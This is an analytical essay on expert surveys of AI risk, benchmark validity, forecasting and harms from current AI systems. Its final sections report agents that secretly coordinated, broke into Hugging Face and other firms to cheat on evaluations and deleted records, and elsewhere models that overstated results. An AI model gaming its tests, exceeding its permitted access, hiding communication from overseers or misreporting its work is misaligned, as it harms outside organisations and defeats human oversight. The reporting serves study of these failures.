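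Could something similar be inflating the extinction figures? Grace and colleagues themselves cite the most worrying case. When Karger and colleagues asked American college graduates about existential risk from AI, the answers fell by a factor of nearly a million if the question came with examples of very unlikely events and their odds. Grace and colleagues suspect that AI researchers, who are used to numbers, would shift less. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities, where you would expect lower ones if experience with rare events brought estimates down. I don't find this

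 decisive, since people who find the risk plausible are also the ones most likely to spend time thinking about it.

Karger's team ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 that produced lower numbers. Participants estimated the chance that AI drives humanity extinct by 2100, and the median was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. The tournament covered a shorter period than most of the AI Impacts questions and left out disempowerment, so you would expect lower numbers. Even so, a summary of expert opinion on extinction would have to give a range, from well under 1 per cent to about 10 per cent.

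The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel had a different problem, in how its results were reported. Its organisers described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030, then asked members what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick each description as the best match for reality. The average answer for rapid progress was 23 per cent, and the Forecasting Research Institute presented this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. Critics objected that the share of members expected to pick a description is different from the probability that it will prove correct.

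The 23 per cent figure is a forecast of how many panellists will call AI progress rapid, and only indirectly a forecast of the progress itself. Suppose one panellist is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Another sees a 23 per cent chance of progress so fast that the whole panel will call it rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to. Both answer 23 per cent, although the first gives rapid progress no chance. The organisers asked about the panel's votes because "rapid progress" has no agreed test, whereas anyone can count the votes in 2030 and score the forecasts against them.

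### Who answers

Most people invited to these surveys didn't reply. The response rate was 15 per cent for AI Impacts, about 10 per cent for Field and 7.6 per cent in London. The London rate counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but only 4,260 of the 99,516 people invited, or 4.3 per cent, were in the final analysis.

Only 15 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted responded, so their answers alone establish very little about what the whole group thinks. If half of the respondents gave extinction at least a 5 per cent chance, the share in the whole group could be anywhere from 7.5 per cent, if all the non-respondents would have given a lower number, to 92.5 per cent, if they would all have given 5 per cent or more. Neither extreme is believable, but narrowing the range takes some knowledge of the non-respondents.

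In Scientific American, Melanie Mitchell raised the question of who answers these surveys. People who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about its dangers. To reduce this bias, AI Impacts described the subject only vaguely in its invitations and offered everyone $50, after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate substantially. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. Only about one respondent in ten had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so the sample can't have consisted mainly of campaigners. These precautions and findings make a very large bias less likely, but they can't exclude a moderate one, because worried researchers within each group may still have replied more often than the rest.

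O'Donovan and colleagues, the London team, did not pay their respondents and accept that these people probably selected themselves to some extent. Both teams also had a point of view. Grace's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, support a lot of work on AI risk, while O'Donovan and colleagues argue that a few powerful voices have exaggerated the extreme threats. Nothing suggests that either team distorted its results, but it is unsurprising that Grace's team asked for the probability of extinction and the London team left respondents to bring it up themselves.

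The surveys define "AI researcher" differently. AI Impacts contacted people who had published a paper in one of six selective venues. The London list included anyone who had posted a paper in four AI-related categories between January 2020 and February 2024, including social scientists who study AI and scientists in other fields who only use it. Yoshua Bengio and Neel Nanda answered the AI Impacts survey and agreed to let Grace's team thank them by name. Each counted as one response in 2,778, the same as a student with a single paper. Equal weighting is right for measuring what the field thinks, but less obviously right for deciding whether the field is correct, if some people have thought about the question for years and others for a minute.

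People at the leading AI companies are a small part of any such sample. In the London survey, 77 per cent of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. Those who worked in firms were more likely than the others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and more likely to name hype as their main concern. Their answers differ from the warnings that OpenAI and Anthropic staff gave in 2026, but the survey took place two years earlier, and "firms" covers every business that employs someone who writes AI papers. Surveys of authors are a poor way to learn what the few thousand people with access to unreleased models think.

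### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Some safety researchers suspect that their colleagues are relaxed about AI because they have never heard the case for worrying. To test this, Field asked respondents how well they knew terms from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea behind Bengio's argument that a system with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running. Only 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it. (The paper's abstract overstates how unfamiliar the term was by reporting that only 21 per cent had heard of it.) The share who knew a term well or fairly well was 23 per cent for scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, and 47 per cent for the alignment problem.

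Respondents who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off" AIs that behave badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23. Squaring that gives about 0.05, so differences in familiarity go with only about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. The direction of cause is also unclear, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. And around ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Safety researchers generally know the term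 and worry about the risks, so this group alone could account for much of the correlation.

Field also ran a small experiment that bears on whether ignorance is the main cause of doubt. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, read a short text, and rated the statements again. The text was either one of three warnings about technology or a *Wired* article that didn't discuss AGI or extinction. If ignorance were the main cause, the warnings should have changed opinions more than the *Wired* article did, but opinions hardly changed whichever text people read. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because just 87 people completed this part, about 22 per text, and people learn little about a field from a few minutes' reading.

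Most respondents didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", but about half (51 per cent) agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is roughly what the idea predicts.

Field found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning than the others. A sceptic could infer that alarm comes from not understanding how the systems work, as many sceptics claim. If that inference is too hasty, so is the opposite one, that researchers are unconcerned because they know little about AI's possible dangers. The survey does establish that researchers with expertise in building AI may have little expertise in its dangers.

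### Human-level AI, and how fast to go

Sceptics can cite the AAAI survey, in which 76 per cent doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Their opponents can cite the London survey, in which 51 per cent agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed, or the AI Impacts forecast of an even chance of human-level AI by 2047. These findings are compatible because a researcher can think that bigger versions of today's models won't be enough, but that somebody will find the missing ideas in about twenty years. Field's results fit the same pattern, with 27 per cent of respondents agreeing that existing methods can produce AGI. Most respondents to the AAAI survey shared LeCun's doubts about scaling, but the surveys don't show similar support for his view that the danger is negligible.

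All these answers are old by the field's standards. People answered the AI Impacts survey when ChatGPT was less than a year old, and the London survey before OpenAI's o3 did well on Chollet's puzzles. The AAAI and Field results came out in 2025, so they also predate the agents that broke out of their sandboxes in 2026 and the mathematical results of that autumn. "Current approaches" in the AAAI question meant the approaches of 2025 at the latest. Companies have since put far more effort into training models on problems with checkable answers, and it is debatable whether that counts as scaling up the old approach or something new.

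Opinions about timing can change fast. Between 2016 and 2022, the date forecast for human-level AI in the AI Impacts surveys moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. By October 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, it had moved to 2047. Even the 2023 respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, but it took about three. So it would be a mistake to quote the 2047 date or the 76 per cent as what researchers think in December 2026.

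Timelines look no shorter in the most recent detailed forecast, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026). In April and May, its panel estimated when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

Those dates assume that the milestone comes this century. If an expert thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it doesn't, and she answers 2050, she is giving only a 40 per cent chance that it happens by then, so her even-odds date is later. The question was about occupations, and that wording produced much later dates in the AI Impacts survey. The panel answered before the summer's break-ins and the autumn's proofs, so its next update should be more informative.

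Researchers disagreed about how fast AI should develop. In 2023, AI Impacts asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose slower, 27 per cent the current speed and 38 per cent faster. In the London survey, four in ten rejected the idea that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29 per cent supported it, according to Tech Brew (2025). Researchers in that survey who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 per cent, against 1 per cent of those who didn't), but they were also more likely to want development to go as fast as possible.

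By November 2026 opinion may have shifted. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development (work on the most capable models). The three results, 35 per cent in 2023, 40 per cent in 2024 and more than half in 2026, are not comparable enough to show a steady rise in alarm. Someone who was happy with the existing pace would have counted against slowing down in 2023 but could have counted against maximum speed in 2024. "Slowing or stopping" also combines two different policies, and in the AAAI survey 70 per cent opposed halting AGI research until people can fully control such systems.

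A real shift in opinion would not be surprising after a year in which agents hacked outside companies and Coxon resigned in public. But Sandle's article reports someone else's survey, and its headline figure can show such a shift only if the respondents and answer choices were similar to those in the earlier surveys.

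## Whether test results carry over to real work and research

Specialists rarely dispute the models' test scores, but they disagree about what the scores imply for work outside tests. Marcus expects AI to be much weaker where answers can't be checked quickly, Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take decades to transform the economy, and Christiano thinks it could take over AI research within a few years. Much of this disagreement is about construct validity, or how well a test measures what people take it to measure.

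### A coding test and a coding job

SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of AI programming, has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. Each is based on a real report of a bug or a missing feature. The model gets the report and the project's code, and must change the code so that it passes a set of automated tests. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in June 2026, at 95 per cent.

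Suppose a company that runs a hotel booking system sees this score and considers using Fable to fix faults in its software. Some of the skill should carry over, because the company's engineers also have to read code they didn't write and fix it without breaking anything else. But before a hotel's complaint about odd prices on Sundays becomes a usable fault report, somebody has to find out whether the prices are wrong, which program produced them, and whether another hotel relies on them. The company may also have no automatic test that would catch the fault. And a model may have seen some of the SWE-bench fixes in training, because they are public, whereas the company's code is private.

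Code can also pass the tests and still be bad. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had maintainers of some of these projects review AI-written changes. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. Models from 2024 and 2025 wrote those changes, so the share may be lower now, but the booking company can't tell that from the benchmark score alone.

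The score could also understate how useful a model is, because the model works alone on the benchmark. In a company, an engineer can answer its questions and finish work it gets partly right. A model that often fails can still save time if its failures are easy to spot.

### Office work

The research group Epoch AI tried to avoid these problems by testing models on its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help. Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees.

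In the first round, in October, the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces if a person had submitted it. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their word limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Setting the limit too low is an easy mistake to make, but a competent researcher would have wondered why so many answers were missing.

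The second round, in November, included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although they are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They did better at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

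The finding that no model passed any task makes the models look less capable than they are, because Epoch had already removed a task, making a basic chart, that Fable 5.1 usually did acceptably on the first try. Epoch's staff now use AI for part of that work. If a test drops each task that AI learns to do, models will always fail the remaining ones. The average score is more informative, and for the best Claude model it rose from 65 to 82 per cent in about a month. These are only a few tasks from one small organisation, whose staff may have unusually strict standards for charts.

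The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, including architecture, animation and audio. It consists of real freelance projects, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as a professional's. When the index came out in 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. By July 2026 Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the rise came from a better set-up around the model. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and up to 24 hours of computing time per project.

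Models have done far better on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* discusses how they matched human experts on it while AI's effects on the economy stayed small. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both benchmarks and a third one. They expect models with better scores to be more useful, but they don't expect the scores to show that AI can do a whole job, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. People in ordinary jobs spend much of the day working out what the task is.

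Low scores can mislead too, because people who design benchmarks look for tasks that current models fail. A test that every model passes cannot be used to compare them. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark in November that covers fields such as chip design, law and finance. The best model scored 12 per cent, but that does not necessarily show that AI is nowhere near professional work. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, also started low. The best was 2 per cent in late 2024, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest version, according to Latent Space.

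### Programmers with and without AI

The most direct way to find out whether AI helps people work is to choose at random which tasks they can use it for. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 per cent faster.

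The 19 per cent slowdown that commentators still quote was measured with tools that came out before agents could work alone for hours. METR tried to repeat the experiment with later tools and reported the results in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, though the margin of error ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some kept the tasks on which they expected it to help most out of the experiment.

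The trial is no longer good evidence that AI slows experts down. But it still shows how wrong people can be about their own productivity, which matters because much of the evidence about AI's usefulness comes from asking its users.

### AI research

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on AI doing research inside a company. Its report *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed without help 46 per cent of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied a lot with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed in 75 per cent of those that involved writing complex code for running finished models.

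An agent that succeeds 46 per cent of the time can save a researcher time if its work is quick to check. If a task takes her three hours, she might spend half an hour checking the agent's work and then do the task herself if the agent failed. At a 23 per cent success rate, she would spend an average of 2.8 hours on the task. At 46 per cent, she would spend 2.1 hours, so doubling the success rate more than quadruples the time she saves. If checking took an hour and a half, she would be better off doing everything herself, even at 46 per cent.

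OpenAI's success rate could mislead for two reasons. First, researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the rate can rise because they have learned what agents are good at, or fall because they have become more ambitious. Second, the method, described in OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report (September 2026), relies on an AI to judge whether each task succeeded and leaves out tasks whose outcome it couldn't determine. AI is not an ideal judge of AI work, since Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. The September report also found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to step in at least once.

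These figures are much lower than results on tests. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's best-known measure, the length of task that an AI agent has an even chance of completing, based on how long the task takes a person. They found that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years. By early 2026 METR put it at more than ten hours for the best models. On OpenAI's real tasks in October, agents still had slightly less than an even chance of completing work that takes a person two to four hours. Some of the difference may come from how METR timed its tasks, because its human testers were often new to the code and took longer than an insider would. But the difference also fits with test tasks being tidier than real ones.

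OpenAI said in September that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Such a system can be very useful without having good ideas of its own, so Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether models could come up with one. In October, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had never seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, though they already knew about the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

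This result fits poorly with the idea, shared by Marcus and Narayanan, that AI does well wherever answers can be checked. Researchers can check a training method by running it and measuring the result, but each check takes time and money, whereas a proof checker can reject thousands of bad steps quickly and at almost no cost. A model that succeeds by trying many ideas and keeping the best may need more tries than are practical here, while a good researcher guesses in advance which experiments to run. The time and money needed for each check may matter as much as whether checking is possible. However, this is only one invention, and the human method was presumably the best of many that people had tried.

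In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on real research questions whose answers nobody had published yet. Agents did all the engineering on two of them, but the people who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. This matches what many of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues had predicted a year earlier, that AI would have more trouble coming up with good ideas than carrying them out.

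Christiano's argument depends less on whether AI can replace a researcher than on whether each improvement in the models speeds up the next one enough. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues tried to estimate this from existing data in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). In their model, AI progress keeps accelerating without extra people or chips if each additional point on Epoch's index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. They also distinguish narrow abilities, such as making training cheaper, from broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. AI research could accelerate while office work hardly changed, and Christiano and Narayanan would then both be partly right.

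The 9 per cent figure is based on engineers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up, and METR's first trial showed that such estimates can be wrong even about whether AI helps. If engineers still overestimate the benefit, the true figure is lower and the threshold is further away.

### How good the forecasts were

At the end of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how well the best AI would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. The median forecast was 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed on 20 December, about five years earlier than the median forecast.

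A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. The best models had previously solved one each, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Luck matters with so few problems, since a model that could solve 14 per cent of them in the long run would still get five or more right about one time in twenty. So the experts were probably much too pessimistic, but the result exaggerates their error. In earlier work, the institute also found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

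People who followed AI closely made better forecasts in a survey by the website AI Digest, which 421 people answered around the end of 2024. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened. Half of the respondents expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were not a typical group.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
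|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: programming | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: computer security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
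| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were about right overall, although people who answered late had less to predict. OpenAI announced its model o3 while the survey was open, which raised the FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 per cent. The SWE-bench forecast was too high, but models passed 88 per cent only a few months later than predicted, in the first half of 2026.

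People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted AI's fast progress on benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later. Two people can therefore predict the same scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will do everyone's job, because they disagree about what the scores mean. Another benchmark result that matches predictions would not settle this disagreement.

Revenue comes closer to measuring usefulness, because customers have to find a product worth paying for, and even these optimists' revenue forecasts were far too low. The survey's outdated starting figure explains only part of the error. Epoch calculated that the companies started from about $6.4 billion. Tripling, the high end of what many forecasters assumed, would have brought revenue to $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold. This is some evidence that AI was becoming useful faster than either side expected,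 though a company may pay for AI for a year or two before it learns whether the purchase was worthwhile.

Some of the most famous predictions were wrong in the other direction. In April 2024 Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years. By April 2026, when that deadline passed, he had moved the date to the end of 2026 or 2027. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei wrote that "powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. One ability on his list, proving unsolved theorems, had arrived by 2026. But with less than a month of the year left, no publicly tested model can do what Epoch expects of an ordinary employee. Musk's first date was therefore wrong, and powerful AI will almost certainly not arrive in 2026, the earliest date Amodei considered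 possible.

Some people think AGI has arrived or is close. Latent Space reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, declared AGI had arrived when GPT-6 Astra came out in September. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asks whether AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and answers "almost". Mollick no longer sees the gaps as simple errors or made-up facts, which makes them harder to describe. This definition of AGI leaves out most actual jobs, as Mollick says, so a system could meet it and still not replace Epoch's staff.

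Experts who forecast AI test scores have mostly been about right or too pessimistic, while the company leaders who forecast general human-level AI have been too optimistic. One explanation is that a good score is easier to reach than the ability people assume it shows. If so, Amodei and Musk were wrong mainly about how much human work the models' improvement would cover, and less about how fast the models would improve.

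### Which claims of limitation have failed

Language models can do more than rearrange what people have already written. The best evidence is the mathematical proofs of 2026, but there is also evidence from ARC-AGI-3, an interactive successor to Chollet's puzzles, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent. MindStudio points out that OpenAI ran the model with an adapter that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next, while older models had no such help. That makes the comparison with older models unfair, but the puzzles were still new to GPT-6 Astra. The organisation behind the benchmark warns that the score doesn't prove general intelligence.

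OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, so the strong claim that errors pile up too fast for agents to finish long tasks is wrong. A weaker version still holds, because people have to step in on most of the longer tasks that succeed.

The claim that current models have poor judgement in open-ended work has held up best. The same weakness appeared in Epoch's staff tasks, Epoch's training-method test and the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which used different models and different kinds of work. The models can carry out a plan but are bad at deciding which experiment is worth running, noticing that a result makes no sense, and judging their own work. This may be partly because they don't learn much from practice. When Epoch had models play a complicated board game repeatedly, it saw little evidence that they improved with experience, according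 to the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The leading companies have released better models since, so that test is worth repeating.

Nobody knows yet whether poor judgement is a lasting limit, as LeCun's view would suggest, or will fade as the models improve, as many of the company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expect. Fable's rise from 65 to 82 per cent supports the view that it will fade. But the remaining 18 per cent could be harder to gain, because Hong and colleagues suspect that models pick up the easier points first.

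A better test would take every task that arrives at several companies over six months, before anyone decides which ones suit AI, and assign each at random either to an agent working alone or to an employee who can use AI as usual. Nobody would have to work without AI, a requirement that was the problem in METR's second trial. Judges who don't know who did the work would grade it. The companies would also record all the time people spent explaining tasks and checking and repairing the work, and would look for faults that appeared months later. They would keep the list of tasks fixed, even after AI had learned to do some of them.

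If agents did as well as employees on nearly all of these tasks, including the vague ones, few claims about AI's limits would still hold for office work. If, after several more generations of models, agents still did well only on the clearly described tasks even though their benchmark scores had kept rising, LeCun and Marcus would have a much stronger case.

Epoch's method already works for research and mostly needs repeating with dozens of unpublished inventions instead of one. Companies could also publish the share of their technical advances that AI produced, as Cunningham and colleagues have asked. That share would be better evidence than the number of tasks their agents complete, because a laboratory can finish thousands of tasks without discovering anything.

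## Whether current systems can do severe harm

A system with poor judgement in open-ended work can still do damage. In July 2026, agents that couldn't solve the problems in a security test broke into another company to look for the answers. Specialists disagree about how much this matters, partly because "AI is dangerous" can mean at least four things:

1. AI systems already cause everyday harm, mostly through errors and careless use.
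2. They help people do serious harm on purpose.
3. They sometimes act outside their instructions.
4. They could cause a catastrophe by themselves.

A person can accept the first three claims and reject the fourth. Hubinger, who considers the risk from existing models low, is close to that position. LeCun rejects the third as well, because he thinks the agents did what people asked.

Hardly anyone disputes that current systems cause everyday harm. Hospitals experienced it with Epic's sepsis tool, and since 2023 American courts have fined lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. This kind of harm usually affects one person at a time, so a hospital or court can notice it and change its practice. The total harm can be large, but it is a poor guide to whether AI could cause a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would leave nobody the chance to learn from the first mistake.

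### Criminals with better tools

The best evidence that AI helps people do serious harm comes from computer crime. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

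Other countries noticed a rise too. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of break-ins in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the spring's daily rate, when there were fewer than 200 a month (Nippon.com, November 2026, *Double Trouble*). AI probably played a part in many of these cases, but the regulator counts every kind of unauthorised access, so we can't tell from its figures how large a part. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, December 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*).

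An attack that isn't novel can still do much more harm once it becomes cheap. Suppose a criminal has a 1 in 500 chance of extorting $20,000 from a small dental clinic, so that an attempt is worth $40 on average. That is too little to justify half a day of a skilled person's work, but if an agent can make the attempt for $5, every clinic in the country becomes worth attacking. Many small organisations have been safe mainly because attacking them wasn't worth the effort, and they are also the least likely to follow good security practice.

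By mid-November, people had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). At that rate, the number exploited has also roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. Much of the increase in recorded flaws comes from defenders looking for flaws to fix, which will help if they can fix them quickly enough.

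The Binance theft is weaker evidence that current AI systems can do severe harm than it appears. In late October hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange, and the FBI blamed North Korea. The hackers hijacked an AI tool belonging to Binance, but the security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post (November 2026), in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, that the other steps needed no AI.

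Criminals' attacks this autumn also lag behind what the best models can do. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. A real company would be harder to attack, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. But both models did original security research along the way, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April. The attackers the UK agency described often used cheap open models, which are some months behind the best ones, so the agency's judgement that the attacks were not novel may not hold for long.

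There is much less public evidence about biological weapons, and most of it comes from Anthropic. Veiga reports that in September the company said it had blocked people from using its models for research that could have led to such weapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply to a critic in which Amodei said that Anthropic had seen "concerning results" in trials of how much its models help people with biology. A blocked attempt shows that somebody was trying, but not that they would have succeeded, and the laboratory work would still have been an obstacle.

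Whether current systems can do severe harm also depends much on whether their safeguards are running. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) says that Anthropic's filters for dangerous biology were off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges between its models and contractors. Contractors are a much smaller and better-known group than the public, so the added risk was probably small. But outsiders who rely on Amodei's argument that misuse depends on safeguards need to know where those safeguards apply, and they learned of this gap only when Anthropic disclosed it.

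### What the agents did in July 2026

Evidence for the third claim, that systems sometimes act outside their instructions, comes mainly from companies' accounts of their own accidents. The fullest account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026. In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service, although the company had meant them to work separately. Some also reached the internet. One team noticed in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a security problem on that service in early July did not know what the notes meant. They had the service rebuilt, which happened to wipe the notes, and restarted the security tests. Within days the agents set up a new message board.

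Agents then broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data, and obtained credentials for its messaging platform. Other agents later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

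The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 problems, and 93 per cent of the problems discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most agents already had the answers they were looking for but kept going, in many cases for days, because they had read that the grader would also check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check that, so the attack added nothing to their scores. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning and then went ahead with it.

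OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models had broken into three outside organisations. Each model was asked to break into a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner.

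- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one. It got into a database with several hundred rows of real data, and it later emerged that it had also deleted records.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. It then used what it had gained to enter a security company's systems.
- **An unreleased research model** broke into one company's application, worked out that the target was real, and stopped.

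Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach at first had noticed anything. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Meta had reported a similar case of its own in August.

All the damage the companies reported could be repaired, mostly by replacing credentials and securing or rebuilding systems. These incidents were therefore much less harmful than an ordinary large data breach. Specialists care about them mainly as evidence of what could happen next.

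### A poorly secured test or weak control

On one reading, people simply failed to secure a test. Ross McKerchar, a security executive at Sophos, described the OpenAI case as "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and drew the same lesson from Anthropic's (McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*). OpenAI supports this reading in its technical report, stating that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident. Anthropic at first called its own cases "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment (the harness is the program that runs the model). It also told Congress in a letter that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later walked the letter back.

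On 9 September, after experiments on the transcripts, Anthropic withdrew its first interpretation, which had relied on the models' written reasoning that the internet they could see was a simulation. To test this, researchers restarted Mythos 5 at points in the middle of the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as much. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown single pieces of the same evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

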